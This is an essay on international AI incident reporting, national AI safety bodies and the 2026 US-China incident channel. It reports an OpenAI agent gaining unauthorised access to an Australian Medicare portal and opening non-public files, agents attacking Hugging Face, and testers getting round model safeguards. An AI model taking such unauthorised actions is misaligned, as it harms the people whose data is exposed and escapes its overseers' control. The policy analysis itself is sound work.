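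*The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (Yanzhong Huang, 2004) traces much of the delay to secrecy rules. Regulations from 1996 treated any outbreak of infectious disease as a state secret until the health ministry or a body it authorised announced it. In late January 2003, Guangdong's health bureau received a "top secret" expert report on the new disease, but nobody cleared to open it was available for three days.

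China had no international duty to report SARS because the version of the International Health Regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Annex 2 of the 2005 version closed that gap, but a treaty has much less effect on who may open a confidential report in a provincial office. In AI, the nearest equivalents to such restrictions are trade secrecy inside companies and classification inside governments. If a developer's safety team needs a lawyer's permission to call the ministry, or the duty officer lacks the clearance to read what the team sends, a 24-hour reporting rule between states will do very little.

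A duty to report doesn't guarantee that states will be open. In September 2019 WHO took the unusual step of announcing publicly that Tanzania had not given it clinical data and test results on patients with suspected Ebola, despite several requests. Tanzania said that it had no Ebola cases. WHO had heard about the patients unofficially. Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets it act on such reports, and Article 10 requires the state concerned to give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses to cooperate and the risk is large enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

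This may be the provision most worth copying for AI. Victims, security researchers and employees will often know about an incident before any government does, and under such a rule their reports could start the process. But the rule requires a body like WHO to receive the reports, and a direct line between two governments doesn't include one.

### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, which host most frontier developers, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House published the American text on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its version the next day. Each has only three sentences on the subject: one establishing a dialogue on risks and benefits, one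 on when the next exchange will take place, and one on the channel.

The most visible difference between the American and Chinese texts is the name of the technology. The American text describes the channel as one for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", and adds that the leaders agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces this text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the Chinese one uses "AI incidents" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the term, replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which does not amount to adopting it.

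Trump uses the new term, "superintelligence", as another name for AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. They should still define it, because many people use the word for systems far beyond human ability, and that definition would exclude an accident with an ordinary AI agent from the channel.

The American and Chinese versions also differ in smaller ways. In the American version, the countries "established" the dialogue and the next exchange would come "by" November, while in the Chinese version they agreed to establish it and the exchange would come "in" November. In both versions, the channel did not exist yet, since the countries were only agreeing to establish it.

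Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the AI dialogue as part of the existing trade talks and held a first session in September, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. It helps that the two men meet often and their staffs know each other, but neither is an obvious emergency contact when an AI agent gets into a power company's network. The armed forces have a separate track, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes an agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Nothing public explains which line an officer should use if a military AI system fails.

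Bessent described the plan more fully in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, reported on 11 November. The direct channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports more narrowly that he referred to serious incidents involving a side's own models.

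That wording places responsibility on the state where the trouble starts, as the nuclear convention does. But it can be hard to tell whose an AI model is, unlike a reactor, especially when its developer has published it for anyone to download and run. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Chinese models now process about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers around the world access to many companies' models. If a Chinese model running on a server in Texas causes an incident, the American government is best placed to notice.

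Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. A preview by the news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, had described the meeting as an attempt to make progress on the hotline. The meeting produced few results. The Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and the White House had still not published its own readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reviewed the summit.

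Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In the Chinese account, Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. Trump said that he and Xi favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, which quotes him in Czech translation. When a reporter asked what that would mean, he said they had not discussed definitions.

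None of these accounts mentions an opening date for the channel or a definition of an incident. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) noted on 21 November that China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for it.

Nearly everything the older treaties specify remains undecided here. Stephen Wu, an investment manager whom AFP consulted, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Police or intelligence services would handle a theft, a cybersecurity agency an intrusion, and financial regulators a crash. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported in September that neither the US nor China had explained which agency would use the line or how it would work.

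A Huxiu commentary describes a sharper disagreement behind the vagueness, over who decides that an event seriously threatens national security and whether one side can set the threshold alone. It says China insists on reciprocity and had not clearly named anyone to take charge of the hotline. This is one commentator's reading, but such a dispute would help explain why the two governments have published so little about a channel they agree on having.

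The word "promptly" also sets no deadline. EconoTimes points out that the public statements do not cover what happens after an alert, so it is unclear whether the receiver must acknowledge it, keep it confidential or refrain from retaliating while the two sides talk.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

The US-China channel would not have covered one of the clearest incidents of 2026, which involved a US developer and the Australian government but not China. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts. The portal belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agent opened non-public files.

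The incident was public by 26 September, about three months later. A notification duty could have shortened the time between the day OpenAI learned what its agent had done and the day it told the Australian government. Measuring that effect would require both dates. Neither that report nor AFP's gives them, so it is unclear whether Australia waited hours or weeks for news the company already had.

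A contact point could not have prevented the access or helped OpenAI notice it sooner, and a developer can be slow to recognise its own agents' work. In a separate case that July, agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face between the 11th and the 13th. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th, but OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

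A duty to report an incident only matters once the developer knows about it. If a rule had applied the Health Regulations' 24-hour limit twice, giving OpenAI 24 hours to tell the American contact point and that office another 24 hours to tell its Australian counterpart, Australia would have heard within two days of OpenAI understanding what had happened. The Australian contact point would then have had to find the people who run the portal. They could have closed the route, saved the server logs before routine deletion removed them, and worked out whose files the agent had opened. Australian privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to assess a breach and tell the people affected, but it cannot start until it knows there was a breach.

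Such a rule would probably have applied if it used a test like Annex 2, because the event was unexpected and crossed a border, but it might not have if it covered only "serious" incidents. OpenAI could see from its records which files the agent had opened, but Australian officials were better placed to judge how sensitive the files were. This is a reason for a low threshold and a very short first message, with details to follow, roughly as in the nuclear convention.

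OpenAI could also have told Australia directly, which requires no treaty and is faster than going through Washington. But through the official route, the host state learns of the problem and can order the developer to stop similar agents, and the receiving state knows that the message is genuine. It would make sense to require both at once, so that the diplomatic message confirms the company's call without delaying it.

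### Whether states would use it

One obvious objection is that states often don't report what embarrasses them, as SARS and Tanzania suggest. With AI, they have a second reason to stay silent, because an honest account of an accident may show a rival what an unreleased model can do and where its developer's controls are weak. Trump opposed sharing AI advances with China in September, the day after the summit where the channel was agreed. He told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead.

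Supporters of a hotline reply that its main purpose is to keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. AFP reports that Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said it was unclear how the American or Chinese government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into either country's sensitive infrastructure. Li Yan (2026), who heads technology and cybersecurity research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, similarly proposed a notification system for safety incidents to reduce misjudgement.

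A government whose AI agent has accidentally entered a rival's power grid has a strong incentive to tell the rival that it was an accident. The incentive to report a disease outbreak is much weaker, because reporting harms the country that does it and mostly benefits others.

The United States and the Soviet Union, which trusted each other less than Washington and Beijing do now, set a precedent in 1971. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. They did not have to share weapon designs or report ordinary accidents. Notification was required when an incident could lead to a dangerous misunderstanding, which both sides wanted to avoid.

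The reply holds for incidents that the other country is likely to notice and might blame on the sender. It gives a government no reason to report an incident that nobody abroad has detected, or one that affects a country too weak to retaliate. Australia, for example, was not going to retaliate against the United States over an incident involving a health insurance portal. Developers need a legal duty to report such incidents, because fear of escalation will not prompt a warning.

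Credibility is also a problem, because a state would claim an accident after a deliberate attack too. To be believed, the sender has to offer evidence the receiver can check, but the objection predicts that states will withhold detailed evidence. This conflict may be less severe than it looks, because some useful evidence reveals little about the model. The sender could share the times at which an agent was active, the network addresses it used and confirmation that its operator has shut it down, and the victim could compare these with its own logs. It would be much harder to prove that nobody ordered the intrusion.

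Some dangerous errors would never reach the channel. Huxiu relays a CNN report that an AI chatbot used by American military analysts during the conflict with Iran falsely found that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces had begun an operation to board the ship before a senior analyst rejected the intelligence. The account calls for caution because CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and Huxiu's page gives two different dates for the episode. If the account is right, the Americans had no accident to announce, because they believed the chatbot's finding. They could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, but that would have disclosed a secret operation, and they might not have believed the answer.

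Finally, a contact point is useful only if the other side answers. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two countries' defence chiefs. A line for the call existed, but China declined, later explaining that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

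## National bodies that could be designated for frontier AI

A contact point for frontier AI needs an office behind it that understands the model involved and can act on a warning. Several national bodies could do this, but their legal powers, budgets and access to models differ so much that designating one as the contact for other states would mean quite different things in the UK, the US, the EU and China.

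### The precedent in chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and has 193 member states. Article VII requires each member to designate or establish a National Authority to deal with other members and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance.

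The same article requires states to implement the treaty in domestic law. Each member must ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids states to do, and enforce the ban with criminal penalties that also apply to its nationals abroad. It must also tell the OPCW which laws it has passed.

Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also an ingredient in plastics, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies make it. A state must declare any plant that produced more than 30 tonnes in a year, and it needs a domestic law requiring companies to report their production. The National Authority typically collects these reports and sends them to the OPCW, whose inspectors can visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes.

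The arrangement cannot work without the domestic law. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and the rules requiring companies to report came at the end of 1999. For more than two and a half years, the government owed the OPCW information it had no proper way to collect.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require a National Authority to be independent, and many are small offices within a ministry. The Convention can work without that independence because OPCW inspectors check what National Authorities report. Frontier AI has no international inspectorate, so other states would have to trust much of what a national body reported.

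### What other states would need to know

Before relying on another country's national body for frontier AI, a government would want to know whether the body has a legal mandate that outlasts a change of minister, and whether it can examine models before release without needing the developer's agreement. It would also ask whether the body has the technical staff to run its own tests, since otherwise the body could only pass on the developer's results. The body needs to be independent of both the companies and political leaders who would prefer a convenient result. It also needs the power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model, or a reliable way to get an office with that power to act.

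| Body | Legal mandate | Access to models | Staff and money | Independence | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute; part of a ministry | Voluntary, often before release | About 100 staff; the best-funded institute | Answers to a minister; publishes research | None |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | No statute of its own; part of the Commerce Department | Voluntary, often before release | $10 million a year; no permanent head | Informal reporting to the White House | None itself; other federal offices have some |
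| EU AI Office | AI Act | Legal right to documents and evaluations | More than 140 staff planned at launch | Part of the European Commission | Can seek changes or withdrawal; Commission can fine |
| EU national authorities | AI Act and national law | Mostly through the AI Office | Varies by country | Required by the Act | Strong over AI products, weak over general-purpose models |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Chinese law and regulations | Mandatory filing before public launch | Large; can call on state-backed laboratories | None from state or Party | Can order suspension |
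| China AI Safety and Development Association | None as a regulator | Through its members | Members' own staff | Many members are state-backed | None |

No body in the table does well on all five. The two institutes best known for testing have no power over developers, and the bodies with power answer to political leaders or have little experience testing frontier AI.

### The UK AI Security Institute

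The British institute, founded in 2023, is strongest in technical skill. Its roughly 100 employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to NewsTimes' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counted eight such national institutes and judged only the British one well-resourced.

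The UK's AI Security Institute sees models before release because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have agreed to show them, as Sandle reported for Reuters in the summer of 2026. Developers can legally refuse. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model, and that the government would consider regulation if it came to seem a better option.

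The institute's independence also rests on custom. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which must both promote and examine the industry. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that the British government pledged to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Nothing suggests that ministers have altered a test result, but if they did, a foreign government relying on the institute would have no statute to cite.

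### The American centre and the powers around it

The American counterpart has been renamed twice in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told federal agencies to adopt his preferred term for AI.

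The United States hosts most frontier developers, but its AI safety centre is in poor condition. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings. Others think that being nearer the president could bring the centre more money and attention. This is possible, but it would not make foreign governments trust the results more.

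The centre does have access to powerful models, through agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 to let the government test them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre oversees a group of specialists from several agencies who look for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But the government did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

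In June, Trump ordered a voluntary pre-release review system. Under it, the government asks companies for previews of powerful new models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Another state cannot judge what an American "pass" means without knowing which tests the model faced. The centre still issues some guidance, including ten voluntary practices it produced with two security agencies for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls. One of these practices is notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

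Other parts of the federal government have power over developers. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, and in June it used that power against a single company's models. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, has opened an investigation of several AI companies. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel testimony and documents. By contrast, the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September has no formal enforcement mechanism. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page promise of internal controls, audits and a board committee. It also describes a new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy.

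Only some American states have mandatory safety rules written for frontier AI. Tam's *United States*, a legal overview from late November, lists California's law, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Several bills in Congress would create federal duties, but none had become law. Under the Hague conventions, a federal country can name several authorities, as Canada does, but a Californian office could hardly represent the United States on a matter of national security.

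The United States might sensibly designate both CAISSI, for technical questions, and a named office with legal powers, probably in the Commerce Department, to take action. If it named only CAISSI, other governments would have a technically skilled contact but no obvious office with the power to act on what they reported.

### The industry's planned standards authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with two other American developers, Anthropic and Google, on their own standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms and gets its funding from them.

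*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the authority, whose name is tentative, would launch in late 2026 or early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, so the current plan does not include federal oversight.

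The proposed authority lacks the legal backing that makes FINRA work, so a frontier developer that disliked its findings could apparently leave. Nearly every American brokerage that deals with the public must join FINRA by law, and a firm that it expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

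*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July article from the Council on Foreign Relations, examines an earlier version of the idea by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Companies would have submitted models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. The article compares industry funding of the body to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the issuers whose debt they rated. It also argues that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies and produce some findings that were themselves security secrets.

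Allies would also hesitate to accept an American body, funded by American companies, as the judge of international standards. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but argues that it cannot replace public oversight. That seems right for designation. The Hague adoption convention lets private organisations do much of a Central Authority's work, but only if they are non-profit and a state accredits and supervises them. On current plans, no state would supervise the standards authority in this way. It could still be useful under a public body, for instance by getting developers to record incidents in the same format.

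### The EU AI Office and the Article 70 authorities

The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems, which are products built on those models, such as a tool that sorts job applications. Different authorities supervise models and systems, and it's easy to misidentify the one that matters to frontier AI.

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to designate at least one "notifying authority", which oversees the organisations that certify risky products, and at least one market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale. One market surveillance authority must serve as the country's single point of contact. These bodies must be independent, and states must give them enough money and skilled staff. Many governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming them.

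Article 88 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. The 27 national single points of contact therefore do not amount to a register of frontier AI regulators. If Spain's authority were investigating a medical product built on an American model, for example, it could demand documents from the product's maker and order the product off the market. If the fault seemed to lie in the model, the authority could not give orders to the model's developer under the rules for general-purpose models. It could ask the AI Office for information it needed to finish the case, and the Office would have 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant.

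Centralising this work makes sense because few national authorities could hire a frontier testing team, and developers would otherwise face 27 separate assessments of the same model. For other states, the AI Office is therefore the body to designate in Europe. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with access that may include source code, and request that a developer reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

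These enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments that summer left the rules for general-purpose models intact (Haggard and McKinney, 2026, *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*) but delayed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, which also postponed the national authorities' largest task. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists.

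The Office has two other weaknesses as a partner for foreign governments. It is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the countries whose companies the Office supervises. And the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which remain the responsibility of the member states. A foreign government would have to send a warning about a military AI system to a member state's government, where the Article 70 contact would probably be the wrong office too.

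### China, South Korea and Japan

China has a regulator with strong powers and a separate group that talks to foreign safety researchers. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), leads on the rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Officials can require companies to explain their training data and algorithms, and can order a service to stop.

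The CAC's concerns overlap only partly with those of the British institute. Under Chinese technical guidance from 2024, companies should test models with at least 2,000 questions, covering threats to "core socialist values" along with discrimination, commercial violations and other harms. The 2023 rules do not apply to models that are not offered to the public in China, so they can exclude a company's internal models. The CAC shares its staff and leadership with an office of the Communist Party, so it is not independent of the government.

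The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025, presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. It brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, and has no regulatory power. Foreign testers would have more to discuss with its members than with the CAC, but the members could not stop a release, so China might need to designate both bodies.

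South Korea has made more progress in linking a law to an institute. Its AI act took effect in January 2026, applies to foreign systems that affect the Korean market, and requires major foreign developers to appoint a local agent. Haggard and McKinney stress that officials are still working out what safety evaluation must involve and what the Korean institute may do. Japan's institute now evaluates frontier models too, but under a law that sets national aims and places few obligations on developers. Both countries depend on the leading foreign developers wanting to sell there.

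### The network of institutes

The institutes already have a forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes the work more accurately, since they mostly compare ways of measuring models.

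It grew out of closer ties between two of its members, Britain and the United States. In April 2024 they agreed to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models and to build a common approach to testing, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced. Later that year their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Both institutes found that they could get round the Anthropic model's built-in safeguards.

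The network first ran a pilot exercise on Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model, and found that small differences in method could change the results. In a second exercise, institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers caught mistakes by the AI model grading the answers. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents on tasks involving leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Testers learnt that they had to read the record of an agent's steps, because they could not always tell from the pass rate alone whether a test was broken, or whether an agent had refused a task or lacked the skill to complete it.

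These findings are useful to any government that wants to rely on another's tests. They are less informative about the risks of the newest systems, because the group exercises used publicly available models. A confidential model is harder to share among ten members, and the developer or its host state may object.

The network is not based on a treaty and cannot require a member to test anything, disclose a result or warn the others. In April 2026, Reuters reported that Britain would publish its best practice on evaluation at the institutes' July meeting, and that it wanted to work more closely with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Those countries can pool their skills, but doing so does not give them access to a model held in California.

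### The American restrictions of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards and Mythos is available to fewer users. On 12 June the US government directed the company to suspend access for foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this is the first time the US is known to have applied export controls to a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

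The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways round the safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic complied but objected that the problem was narrow. It thought the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also said officials had given it only spoken evidence of the flaw.

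Anthropic switched the two models off for every customer rather than try to sort users by nationality. The order therefore disrupted service for Americans too, which may discourage future orders. Narayan responded that the pause had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States, raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion British investment in AI chips, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Chips could help Britain run or train its own models, but they would not have kept Fable 5 available there.

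The second restriction affected the testers themselves, and in early September the British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

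Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, and a US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

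The American reason has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws could help an attacker who stole it from a foreign laboratory, and a few weeks' head start lets a government repair its own systems. But the reported request set no public time limit, and no account of it mentions a law that required the companies to agree. Public evidence does not show whether the White House also prompted Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, although the decision is consistent with the request.

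The block did not last. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so the claim at first rested on one newspaper. The next day Narayan confirmed in a speech that Britain had kept its early access. When Bloomberg asked how durable the agreement was, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

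Britain could not count on seeing a model, even though it had the best-funded institute in the world, years of good relations with the companies and a close alliance with their host state. A weaker state would have even less to bargain with. In June the host government used legal force to stop the whole service. To restrict access in September, it apparently needed only to ask, because the access had been voluntary.

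A legal right to test, such as the EU's, would help if the US government only asked a developer to withhold a model, but perhaps not if it issued an export order. If the order barred foreigners from accessing a model that the Commission wanted to evaluate, the developer could not comply with both. Its easiest option might be to withdraw the model from Europe, which would leave the Commission with much less reason to examine it and less leverage to do so.

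Designating a body therefore does little unless the host state also promises not to obstruct it. A workable promise might let the host state examine a model first for a fixed number of days, and require it to give reasons for any longer delay. The United States would give up some freedom under such a rule but would keep the head start its officials said they wanted.

### What the Council of Europe convention asks for

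The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that requires states to designate oversight bodies for AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU.

Article 26 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires each party to establish or designate one or more "effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance. These must be independent and impartial, and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. If a country has several, it must help them cooperate. Another article calls for the parties to exchange information about effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On paper, Article 26 specifies national bodies better than Article VII of the Chemical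 Weapons Convention, which does not require them to be independent.

The Convention leaves much to each state, though. Its duties apply to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private companies, a party must address the risks but may choose its own measures instead of applying the Convention's obligations directly. This discretion is significant because nearly all frontier developers are private.

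Under Article 3, a party also need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that it respects international law and democratic institutions. The Convention does not apply to national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exemptions will often cover an unreleased frontier model or an agent that breaks into a power grid.

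The Convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. It had not entered into force by the end of 2025. Signing commits a government to much less than ratifying does, and the Biden administration signed for the United States before policy in Washington changed. Even if many countries ratify the Convention, their oversight bodies might be data protection or human rights offices, which would suit its purpose but could not test a frontier model.

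### Crisis powers for the institutes

Wilkinson and colleagues think that governments will agree on little until an AI crisis forces them to, and want the institutes to be ready when it does. They recommend giving the institutes formal crisis mandates instead of purely advisory roles, and funding them accordingly. Domestic law would set the conditions that trigger emergency powers, such as demanding data quickly or temporarily restricting a system. Courts and public scrutiny would limit the use of these powers. The network would host teams of experts who could travel or work together during an emergency, probably starting among allies that already share intelligence.

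The institutes are attractive candidates because they could act quickly. They already have staff who can read the technical evidence, as well as relationships with the developers, while a ministry starting from nothing would lose days. Some treaty proposals go further and would let institutes pause development, though Wilkinson and colleagues are concerned with emergencies.

However, developers may stop cooperating with a tester that can shut them down. At present, an engineer can show the British institute a worrying result and get help with it. If the same result could trigger an order, the company's lawyers would want to see it first, and the institute might later receive a narrower version of the model. This would do the most harm in quiet times, when the institute does nearly all its work and most needs developers to be candid.

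Voluntary access has been limited enough that losing it could be acceptable. In the spring of 2024, months after the British institute opened, several leading developers had still not let it test their new models before release, although it had no power over them. In September 2026 it lost access for reasons unrelated to regulation. The objection assumes a stable bargain in which an institute gets access in return for having no power over developers, but host states and companies can both withdraw from that bargain.

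Aviation suggests a way to separate the two roles. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, can ground aircraft. The board cannot punish airlines, but it can subpoena evidence, so its access doesn't depend on goodwill. An AI institute could similarly have a legal right to test models and a duty to report specified dangers, with a minister or supervisory authority deciding how to respond. Developers would still be somewhat less candid because they would know that bad findings had consequences, but their engineers would not be working with the same people who issue orders.

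This seems better than making the institutes regulators, particularly in the United States, where the crisis power would go to CAISSI, which currently has no permanent head and reports informally to the White House. It would also take some pressure off the testers, who would not have to judge whether a finding justified the economic damage of a shutdown. In a country that hosts no frontier developer, though, the minister could restrict a model's use only within that country.

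## Mutual recognition of tests, audits and approvals

Few governments can test a frontier model themselves, and developers do not want to repeat the same tests for every government that can. Mutual recognition, which lets one state rely on another's tests, audits or approvals, could help both. Whether it would work for AI depends on how far officials can trust a test run in another country, and on what they can do when the result is wrong.

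Mutual recognition lets states keep their own rules while accepting each other's approvals, whereas harmonisation has them adopt the same rules. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that West Germany could not keep Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, off its market just because it contained less alcohol than German law required. Germany could keep its rule for German producers, but it had to let in a drink that France considered acceptable.

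An equivalence decision is a unilateral judgement that another state's system is good enough. The European Commission makes such decisions about data protection, and it can withdraw them without the other country's consent. States commit to even less when they only share information. Under their 2024 agreement, the British and American AI safety institutes could read each other's findings, but neither had to rely on them.

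Mutual recognition usually requires some harmonisation first, because a government is unlikely to accept the result of a test it considers badly designed. AI executives asked for common standards at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and companies must follow them. Governments would still need to decide whose tests count as proof that a model meets a common standard.

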